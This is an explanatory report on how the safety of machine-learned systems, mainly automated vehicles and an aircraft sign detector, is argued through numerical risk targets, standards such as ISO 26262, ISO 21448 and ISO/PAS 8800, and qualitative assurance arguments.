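# Quantitative targets and qualitative arguments in demonstrating the safety of AI systems

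## What does it mean to demonstrate that an AI system is safe?

Demonstrating that an AI system is safe means giving good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe that it will not cause unacceptable harm when used as its makers intend. One kind of reason is a quantitative target, a numerical limit such as a maximum failure rate, together with measurements showing that the system stays within it. Another is a qualitative argument, which is based on how people designed, analysed and built the system rather than on a measured rate. Most demonstrations use both. Engineers disagree about how far either can be relied on, especially for systems that learn their behaviour from data.

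A carmaker might claim that its pedestrian detector, software that finds people in camera images so that the car can brake for them, is safe enough. To support the claim, testers might run the detector on many thousands of recorded encounters and show that it misses less than a stated share of the people in them. Engineers might instead explain that they trained it on images of night, rain and half-hidden pedestrians and searched for conditions in which it fails. They might add that a radar and a laser scanner cover the same stretch of road in case the camera misses someone. The test measures how often the detector misses people, but does not show that this rate will hold on roads unlike the recorded ones. The engineers' explanation gives reasons to expect few dangerous misses, without estimating the number.

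Safety is commonly defined as the absence of unreasonable risk, rather than of all risk. Risk is commonly defined as expected harm, which depends on both the probability of an accident and its severity. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) starts from these definitions. It describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets a driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. How much risk is reasonable is a social and legal choice that measurement cannot settle.

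In this field, a claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, design analyses and records of how the team worked. An assurance argument is the structured reasoning that links the claim to the evidence and to the assumptions it rests on. A safety case is the complete documented case that a system is safe for a stated use, with the assurance argument at its core.

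A worked example for the British standards body BSI illustrates how showing that a system meets a numerical target can depend on qualitative arguments. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) requires a road-sign detector to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's path. The car will drive in Britain, but the images come from German roads and a different camera. The engineers therefore remove signs that British roads do not have, and they argue that the two cameras have comparable performance and the same resolution. If they are wrong about the cameras, a good score on those images does not show that the detector will meet the target on this car.

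### Random and systematic failures

Long before cars used machine learning, safety engineers had settled habits about when to use a number, based on a distinction between two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure has a physical cause, such as wear, or radiation that disrupts a chip. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but the failures of many such parts follow a probability distribution. A systematic failure comes from a flaw in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the circumstances that trigger it do. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes the definition in ISO 26262, the international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. By that definition, a systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process,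 the documentation or something similar.

A chip maker can run a large batch of identical parts until some fail, and the failure rate will hold reasonably well for the next batch. This method does not work for software, which does not wear out and has the same flaws in every copy. Engineers learn no more from running a thousand copies on the same input than from running one, and once they correct a flaw, the old failure rate no longer describes the product. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same time. According to the paper, treating such failures as random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design mistakes that cause them.

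The boundary between random and systematic failures is less clear than the definitions suggest. In Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, an engineer cannot see why an extract from one standard lists communication errors as systematic and leakage-current failures as random. The standards nevertheless rely on this distinction. Semiconductor manufacturers must meet numerical limits for random hardware failures and must control systematic failures through a rigorous development process, and they leave systematic failures out of the numerical calculation (Rajaram, 2020).

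ISO 26262 sets four levels of rigour, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), engineers assign a level by estimating how often the vehicle will be in a situation where a malfunction matters, how well the driver could control the result, and how severe the injuries could be. The level determines which development and verification practices the standard requires. Functions that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

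The standard treats the two kinds of failure separately, even when both can occur in one component. If two sufficiently independent elements serve the same safety goal, engineers may develop each to a lower ASIL, and so with less rigour, than a single element would need. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures in such cases, including the failure targets.

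Civil aviation makes the same division more openly. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft safety assessment sets an upper limit on the average probability of each harmful event. For a "minor" failure condition, one that slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work, the limit is one in a thousand per flight hour. Engineers divide these limits among the aircraft's hardware components. By design, the guidance assigns no failure probabilities to software. Software receives a development assurance level instead, which sets how rigorously its developers must look for and correct errors. Both scales depend on severity, so a function whose failure would be more serious gets a higher assurance level and a lower permitted probability. An assurance level does not represent a failure rate, though, and is assigned without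 measuring one.

### Why machine learning upsets the division

If a conventional program ignores pedestrians in yellow coats, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction and change it, but a learned detector has no such instruction. Its developers can add images of yellow coats and retrain it, which will probably help, but some errors always remain. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. No current perception system meets this requirement with certainty, and intensive testing will always reveal violations. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is reasonable for a braking controller but impossible for a perception system.

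Are these residual errors random or systematic? *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats machine-learned models as stochastic by nature and therefore subject to random errors. Pai gives a more exact answer for a model that stops learning once it is in service. Such a model is deterministic: the same image always produces the same response, right or wrong. In that sense its failures are as systematic as any software bug. The images that reach the camera, however, arrive with certain frequencies, and so the wrong responses have a frequency too. Pai defines the model's probability of failure as

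P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x), summed over all possible inputs x,

where P(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model responds wrongly to x and 0 if it responds correctly. The chance lies entirely in P(x). A number that looks like a hardware failure rate is in fact a statement about a model and a place together. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in fog and 0.1% otherwise. Where 1% of encounters happen in fog it misses about 0.2% of pedestrians overall, and where 10% do it misses about 1.1%. Nothing in the software has changed.

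Reliability calculations borrowed from hardware therefore need care. Two copies of a chip may wear out years apart, whereas two cars running the same model will fail on the same image. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* goes further and rejects hardware techniques for machine learning outright, citing the models' non-deterministic behaviour, scale and complexity. Non-determinism is a weak objection for a fixed detector of the kind Pai describes, but a stronger one for chat models, which usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. The paper also objects that failure rates do not reveal unforeseen kinds of harm, which is true for both detectors and chat models.

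A related dispute concerns the V-model, the standard picture of safety-critical development. On the left side of the V, engineers break the system's requirements into increasingly detailed ones; on the right, they integrate the parts and check each against its requirement. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, reports safety engineer Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks this scheme because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. The paper concludes that the statistical foundation of large language models cannot support the hard assurances that safety engineering needs. BMW's engineers nonetheless kept the V-model and used statistical estimation within it. The two positions differ over what counts as a requirement. No learned detector meets a requirement to detect every pedestrian, but testers can check whether one misses fewer than a permitted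 share, although the amount of testing grows quickly as that share shrinks.

Pai expects aviation regulators to require a machine-learned component to have both a development assurance level, as software does, and a probability limit, as hardware does. The available guidance does not yet explain how to turn such a limit into a valid performance requirement for a model.

### Variability in the world and lack of knowledge

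Once engineers describe a model's errors with probabilities, they have to ask what kind of uncertainty each one expresses. Aleatoric uncertainty is variability in the world, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the lane in the next minute, and collecting more data will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which data can reduce. For example, a car that has just started has only an imprecise estimate of its wheel diameters, but measures them more precisely as it drives.

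Both appear in a simplified example from Werling and colleagues. Three sensors, a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the last misses two. Whether a given sensor misses the next pedestrian is an aleatoric matter. Its true miss probability is an epistemic one, because a sensor with a clean record over 1,000 encounters may still miss one pedestrian in 2,000. The calculation allows for this ignorance by assigning the sensors probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, slightly above the observed shares. The car fails to brake when two or more sensors miss, and if the sensors fail independently of one another the probability of that is

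p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 90,000. The recorded encounters supply the three probabilities, but they do not supply the independence. Werling and colleagues assume it for a first analysis, on the ground that the sensors work on different physical principles. That is a qualitative argument in the middle of a numerical one. If heavy snow blinded all three sensors at once, the true figure could be far worse than the formula gives.

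Werling and colleagues do not think a sharp line between the two kinds of uncertainty is essential, because probability theory can include both in an estimate of risk. But it can include only uncertainties that somebody has identified, so their method begins with a systematic search for hazardous scenarios and needs engineers who understand the system's internals well enough to know where the uncertainties lie.

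### The three road-vehicle standards

Three ISO documents each cover part of this question for cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from what the designers specified, and assumes that the specification itself is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require an automated car to slow for bad road surfaces, hitting a pothole at speed is not a malfunction, and the standard's procedure will produce no safety requirement about it. The standard uses probabilities for random hardware failures, but it has no comparable treatment of a sensor that works as built and still sometimes fails to detect something.

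ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", published in 2022, fills part of that gap. It covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing has broken but perception or decision-making is not good enough for the situation and the system behaves hazardously. Under the standard, engineers work through driving scenarios, improve the function in repeated rounds and continue monitoring after release. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can cover different hazards in the same product, such as a lane-keeping assistant. A violent steering movement would overwhelm any driver, so engineers build a simple limiter on steering force, which needs no perception, to ASIL D under ISO 26262. Because the driver can correct a gentle drift out of lane, ISO 21448 allows an acceptable rate for that failure, say one in 1,000 hours, which field tests can confirm.

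This arrangement depends on the driver. From Level 3 upward on the SAE scale of driving automation, the driver may stop watching the road, so there is no one to correct the drift, and much of the vehicle's safety depends on its perception system. For such vehicles, ISO 21448 suggests setting a numerical limit on risk for the whole vehicle, then deriving performance requirements that engineers can verify for each component. Werling and colleagues find the standard vague on how to derive them.

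ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts and extends both earlier standards to cover AI. Hawkins notes that ISO 26262 still covers random hardware faults and classic systematic faults. For insufficiencies in a learned model, ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model for tracing dangerous behaviour to its root causes. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of a training set that lacks some kind of animal because nobody specified it. The gap does no harm until such an animal stands in the road, which is the triggering condition. According to Hawkins, developers must trace each AI safety requirement either to a requirement on the vehicle or to a possible cause of insufficiency, analyse their datasets for gaps, and set a pass criterion for every component test. They must also report any part of the input space where the model does not meet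 its requirements, so that the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle can compensate.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on principles for building an assurance argument specific to each project, rather than prescribing which product characteristics or development steps make an AI system safe enough. ISO explains in the introduction that such detailed requirements are not possible because AI has too many applications, with too many different safety requirements, and the state of the art changes too fast. The clause on assurance arguments includes a subclause titled "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", between subclauses on categories of evidence and on evaluating the argument.

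The new specification does not cover hazard and risk analysis for the vehicle. According to Werling and colleagues, it depends on somebody having already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to turn the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates and other measurable targets for the AI component. They find that neither standard provides a way to do this for cars at Level 3 and above, so the new specification inherits the difficulty from them.

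## Where do numerical safety targets come from?

Before engineers can work out an error rate for a pedestrian detector, somebody has to decide how much risk the whole car may pose. This decision sets a risk acceptance criterion, which is either a maximum level of risk or a rule for judging whether the risk is acceptable. One example is a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Engineers cannot observe the death rate before the car goes on sale, so they also set validation targets, which are measurable values they use to argue that the car meets the criterion. One such target is a limit on how often the car brakes for no reason during test drives.

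ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the criterion. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard lists four principles on which a manufacturer can base one and permits others. Most of the four are older than automated driving and come from railways and British safety law.

### Four principles for accepting risk

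Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the operator of 1,000 driverless taxis could add a second laser scanner to each for £2,000, or £2 million in all. It expects the scanners to prevent one death over the life of the fleet. If it values preventing a death at £2 million, the cost equals the benefit, so it must fit the scanners. If each scanner cost £40,000, the operator would be spending £40 million to prevent one death and could probably refuse.

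Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets numerical bounds on this comparison. For members of the public, it treats a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those bounds, there is no fixed number at which the operator can stop reducing the risk. Its engineers have to list the further measures they could take, estimate what each would cost and achieve, and justify leaving any out.

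GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. If a city's human-driven shuttle buses have killed four people in 200 million kilometres, driverless shuttles may kill no more than one person per 50 million kilometres. A manufacturer can take the figure from accident statistics or from the criterion that an established, comparable system already meets. The principle yields a number only where there is something to compare with, which is a difficulty for general-purpose AI models. Because the comparison is overall, designers may accept more deaths of one kind if they prevent enough deaths of another.

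Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a principle from German railway engineering, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The usual figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, or two deaths among 10,000 children. A new technical system may add at most a twentieth of that to anyone's risk, which gives

0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

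For somebody who spends 100 hours a year in driverless taxis, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and for somebody who spends 500 hours it is five times stricter. Because MEM is not based on the safety record of existing transport, its limit can be far below the current death rate. Road traffic in the European Union kills roughly 45 people per million inhabitants each year, more than four times the MEM limit.

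Positive risk balance compares the harm expected with a new system to the harm expected without it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the idea in 2017, when it made licensing conditional on a reduction in harm compared with human driving. Suppose human drivers would injure 1,000 people in a year. If automated cars prevented 300 of those injuries and caused 100 new ones, the balance would be positive by 200. This figure rests partly on estimates of injuries that never happened.

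Betschinske and colleagues describe all four principles as quantitative, since each needs a benchmark. That description fits ALARP least well because, by their account, its data come from feasibility assessments of further risk-reducing measures, which end in a decision about each measure rather than a comparison with a fixed limit. ExamAI, a German research project on testing AI, proposed using both kinds of reasoning. KANBrief's *Safety in AI systems* (2022) describes the proposal as requiring developers to argue separately that they have reduced the risk as far as practicable, taking cost into account, and that quantitative evidence shows the reduction to be sufficient. Requiring both makes sense because a car can meet its numerical limit even if its makers left out an inexpensive improvement, or have every practicable improvement and still be too dangerous to release.

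### From accident records to a limit

An example in ISO 21448 shows how much judgement goes into even a simple figure. An automatic emergency braking system sometimes brakes when nothing is in the way, and the car behind may then run into it. The example requires such unintended braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Analysts divide the distance that all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions in that year, A:

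B = M / A.

With 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million kilometres, so the system may brake without cause at most once in that distance. Because such statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the requirement stricter. Analysts can also multiply the result by a further safety factor.

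Betschinske and colleagues read the example as a case of positive risk balance, although the standard does not label it that way. The system exists to prevent rear-end collisions and should not cause more of them than it could prevent. They also point out that the benchmark is too strict because it treats every unintended braking as a collision, when most following drivers will stop in time, and too lenient because it assumes the system could prevent every rear-end collision on the road. Analysts can correct for either error, but they have to argue for the size of the correction.

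Aviation has the longest experience with such limits. The full scale for large aircraft runs from minor to catastrophic failure conditions:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Clearly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 10⁻⁷ |
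| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion for catastrophic failures partly from accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which is in effect GAMAB, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours. The regulators' own guidance describes the number 100 as arbitrary.

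Choosing a row in the table also takes judgement. Pai discusses a system that recognises no-entry signs at airports and warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft gets close to one. The analysts rated a missed warning as minor because the pilots are still supposed to see the signs themselves, and the system is extra protection in case they are distracted. If the analysts had rated it major, the same system would have had to meet a limit 100 times stricter.

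### The European figure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless vehicles such as shuttles and lorries on fixed routes. Its best-known number, given in a footnote, is an "indicative" limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year would kill three people a year on average.

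The choice of unit affects which vehicles can easily meet the limit. At an average of 50 km/h, one death per ten million hours equals one death per 500 million kilometres. A shuttle that averages 20 km/h covers only 200 million kilometres in that time, so the same limit allows it two and a half times as many deaths per kilometre.

Manufacturers do not have to use the figure. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the Commission's research centre, stresses that it is only an example. Manufacturers define their own criterion, in any metric, and must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as comparable services in the same conditions. A robotaxi is compared with a taxi, and an automated lorry running between depots with an ordinary lorry. Without good data on a comparable service, the manufacturer may rely on expert judgement or another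 approach. The guide also recommends combining estimates of risk from sensing and design weaknesses with qualitative arguments, and suggests that making the criterion stricter over time may be good practice.

Another weakness of accident statistics as a benchmark is that they include drunk and reckless drivers. Suppose such drivers do a tenth of the driving and cause half of the deaths. A driverless car that matched the average death rate would then be 1.8 times as dangerous as the remaining drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold.

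The regulation also contains numerical requirements that are not levels of risk. For example, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. An inspector can check this on a test track, but the test does not measure how often the vehicle will meet pedestrians who step out from behind a van. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added similar rules for cars that park themselves and left the footnote unchanged. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle in their path. A car at that speed can stop within a few metres, so an absolute requirement is more realistic than it would be on a motorway.

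### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a qualitative standard for automated vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with them than without them. The first aim comes from the law on human driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole country.

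The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June 2026, sets out ten draft principles. They describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The consultation closed on 9 September, and ministers plan to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

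Some people had asked for a numerical safety target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport gives several reasons for not adopting one. Trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Collision figures also arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle that has seen little use on the road.

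These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a collision rate. They are weaker reasons to have no figure at all, because the Act also requires ministers to report every year on whether the vehicles are achieving the two outcomes, which they can hardly do without numbers. The Department for Transport's summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), reports a similar proposal from some respondents, to judge design, testing and engineering practice before deployment and compare the vehicles with human drivers later, as data accumulate.

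The department judges behaviour on the assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. British officials have adapted the assessment that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter training as an examiner. A driving test works for people partly because examiners can assume a great deal about them, for example that someone who notices a pedestrian in a red coat will also notice one in a yellow coat. They cannot assume this of a learned detector, so a smooth and courteous drive is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person.

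The new UN regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark, requiring safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel UN instrument, notes that the text relies on a safety case rather than a single prescribed performance metric. Session reports collected under UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both instruments as depending more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks. How manufacturers should apply the benchmark is still under discussion. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal from May, would have them explain their method, which could compare the vehicle with a defined reference driver or assess its behaviour.

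The UN's vehicle forum voted for the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the draft on 30 July. It becomes binding after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

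### Who bears the risk

Any criterion based on a total or an average can be met while the risk to some group rises. Suppose that human drivers on a city's roads would kill 60 vehicle occupants, 25 pedestrians and 15 cyclists over some period. Automated cars replace them and kill 20 occupants, 35 pedestrians and 5 cyclists. Total deaths have fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60, so the cars satisfy GAMAB and have a positive risk balance. Yet they kill 40% more pedestrians, who get none of the benefit of riding in them.

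An average can also hide new kinds of accident. Automated cars may save lives overall by preventing drunk-driving crashes, but people waiting for a fire engine that one of these cars has blocked could still object. Koopman, a safety engineer and prominent critic of judging automated vehicles by net risk alone, argues that a good average does not excuse conduct that would count as negligence in a human driver, such as running a red light.

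The draft British principles partly meet this objection. One of them calls for avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", but it does not define "disproportionate", so somebody will have to decide whether a 5% or a 40% increase in pedestrian deaths would qualify.

Data from the United States suggest that safer cars need not endanger pedestrians. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's finding that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists than human drivers would have had. The department cautions that these results come from one operator and may not apply to other operators or to Britain. Even if pedestrians as a whole are safer, children or wheelchair users could face a higher risk, and the smaller the group, the longer that risk takes to detect.

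Defenders of numerical targets can reply that the accepted level of deaths is easier to hide without a number. Whoever authorises a fleet accepts some level of deaths, whether or not the authorisation mentions it. Once that level is in writing, critics can object that it is too high or counts the wrong things, or ask for a separate limit for pedestrians. The European Transport Safety Council objected to a draft of the EU rules in this way. It wanted the minimum level of safety to cover serious injuries as well as deaths, and it wanted public authorities to set the acceptable level. The reply is weaker in practice because the EU left the criterion to manufacturers. If only the manufacturer and the approval authority have seen the number, a pedestrian can contest it no more easily than if it were unwritten.

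With a published target, engineers know what they have to achieve, testers know what counts as failure, and a regulator has grounds to act when a fleet does worse. Measurement can inform the choice of target, for instance by establishing how many people taxis kill per million hours, but it cannot establish that taxis are the right comparison, that "no worse" is good enough, or that a passenger may be made safer by putting a pedestrian at greater risk. People who agree on all the facts can disagree about these things. When the Law Commissions, the bodies that review the law in Britain, consulted on the standard for automated vehicles, every respondent agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they could not agree on how much safer. The Commissions recommended that the law make a government minister responsible for setting the standard.

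## How is a safety target turned into an error rate for a model?

People who train an image-recognition model count how many labelled images it gets wrong, so a limit of one failure per thousand flight hours is of little use to them until someone calculates how many wrong answers the limit allows. This calculation converts hours to flights, flights to signs, and signs to images. Each conversion depends on an assumption about how the aircraft operates or how the model fails.

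Pai continues the calculation through to a number of test images for the airport system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign.

### From flight hours to one sign

Because the analysts rated a missing warning as minor, it may happen at most once per thousand flight hours. Missed signs can account for only part of this allowance, because the warning can also fail through a fault in the braking controller, the cockpit warning system or other hardware. Engineers divide the allowance using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Pai takes the shares from an earlier study of the same system, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). An average flight lasts four hours, so the full allowance is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. Missed signs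 get a tenth of that, or 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.

An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or two in ten thousand. The paper gives this limit per taxi operation, although the halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign.

The limit depends heavily on the averages used. An airline that flies one-hour routes meets the same two signs per flight but has only a quarter of the allowance, so its limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, even though the model, the airport and the danger of driving past the sign are unchanged.

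Pai also corrects the earlier fault tree, which treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. A warning can also be missing because the model did not recognise the sign, even when every part works as built. The corrected tree therefore lists inadequate model performance as a basic cause alongside hardware failures, whereas aviation practice usually lists only hardware failures.

### From one sign to twelve images

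The system examines 12 successive camera images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them, which need not be consecutive. This prevents a single false detection from triggering the warning, while still allowing the warning if the model misses the sign in a few images.

The number 12 depends on how quickly the model produces results and how much time it has to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second), and the system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot takes three seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. At top speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. That leaves about 19 of the 85 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection.

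The system misses the sign if the model misses it in 7 or more of the 12 images. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12.

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. There are 792 ways to choose 7, for example, and with p = 0.1 each of them has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵. Adding the terms for 7 to 12 misses gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. Other values of p give:

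| Misses per image | Signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 2 million | 400 times better |
| 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 4 times better |
| 12.4% | 1 in 5,000 | at the limit |
| 15% | 1 in 1,500 | 3 times worse |
| 20% | 1 in 260 | 20 times worse |

Pai therefore requires the model to miss the sign in at most 10% of images and treats 12.4% as the highest miss rate the system could tolerate. The 10% limit corresponds to a recall of at least 0.9, where recall is the share of objects present that a detector finds. On the one-hour flights, a model that missed 10% would have no margin.

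The limit also depends on how many detections the system needs. With five, the model could miss about 17% of images, and with seven, only about 8%. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19%, using a different probability distribution that Pai considers poorly justified. With those values, the binomial formula gives about four missed signs in ten thousand, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections makes it easier for false ones to trigger a warning. Pai's calculation leaves out false detections, and the paper acknowledges that this makes its requirements too optimistic.

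### How many test images?

Nobody can observe the model's true miss rate, only its miss rate on a sample of images. To decide how large the sample should be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from the true value. It gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where n is the number of images, ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the gap is bigger than that.

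The difference between the required rate and the limit is 0.124 − 0.1 = 0.024. Pai uses half of this as a safety margin, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at one in a thousand. The formula then gives 26,393 images. If the model misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. At a miss rate of 11.2%, the system would miss about one sign in 10,000.

Pai ties δ, the chance that a test gives a misleading result, to the size of the safety limit, which concerns the chance that an aircraft gets no warning. The two are separate, so a team could reasonably require a δ much lower than one in a thousand, or accept a higher one, without changing the limit on missed signs.

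Because the sample size depends on the square of ε, a model close to the limit needs far more test images. If the required miss rate were 12% instead of 10%, the same procedure would require about 950,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic, however, because it holds for any distribution of errors. Pai notes that approximating the binomial distribution by a normal one would require fewer images, roughly 6,800 for the original requirement.

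Both figures count independent images from a representative sample. Suppose a team drives up to signs 2,200 times and keeps 12 images from each approach. It has just over 26,393 images, but if those from any one approach are nearly identical, they provide little more information than 2,200 images would. With 2,200, the measured rate could be off by about four percentage points, which is more than the difference between the requirement and the limit.

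### When misses come together

The binomial calculation allows a model that misses one image in ten to be used in a system that may miss only two signs in ten thousand, because it assumes that misses on different images are independent. If a smeared lens caused every miss, the model might miss the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten and in none on the other nine. The miss rate per image would still be 10%, so the model would pass its test, but the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

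Pai's assumptions exclude a smeared lens because they require the camera to work normally and capture the scene faithfully. A smeared lens would have to appear elsewhere in the fault tree. But low sun or a faded sign could have the same effect even with a perfect camera, and 12 images taken within little more than a second will show much the same sun and the same sign.

Even a small amount of correlation between misses is enough to break the target. If a model misses 10% of images independently, but something hides the sign from it for the whole of one approach in about 6,700, those approaches use up all the remaining allowance. They add about a hundredth of a percentage point to the miss rate per image, which is too little to detect with the test of 26,393 images. Partial failures can also break the target. If the model misses half the images on one foggy approach in a hundred, and few enough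 on the others to keep the average at 10%, the system will miss about 20 times as many signs as permitted.

Pai admits that the independence assumption does not hold. The images form a correlated sequence, and the model is deterministic and has no memory, so similar images tend to get the same response. The paper defends the assumption by separating two tasks. Engineers use the binomial model to write the requirements, which meet the safety limit by construction. They must not use it to show that the finished component satisfies those requirements, which they have to test with realistic, correlated sequences.

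This answer works because the requirements still limit missed signs as well as missed images. If testers show on real approaches that the system misses fewer than two signs in ten thousand, it doesn't matter whether the misses on individual images were independent. The 10% figure then serves as a training goal and provides little of the evidence for safety. "By construction" is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the construction assumes independent misses and the images violate that assumption. The 10% figure also no longer reduces the amount of test data needed, since a system at the limit misses one sign in 5,000 and checking that directly takes many thousands of separate approaches.

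Another option is to calculate the risk over the whole approach from the start. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, a 2026 robotics paper, notes that a dangerous area which is hard to detect at one moment will probably be hard to detect at the next, and bounds the risk over a robot's entire path.

### A stop sign on a British road

Hawkins's stop-sign example for BSI uses ISO/PAS 8800 in a similar way. The engineers start with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs expected in that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers decide how many of those frames the model must detect it in for the car to respond safely. They also work out how far away the sign must be for the car to stop without harsh braking, assuming top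 speed and bad road conditions. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

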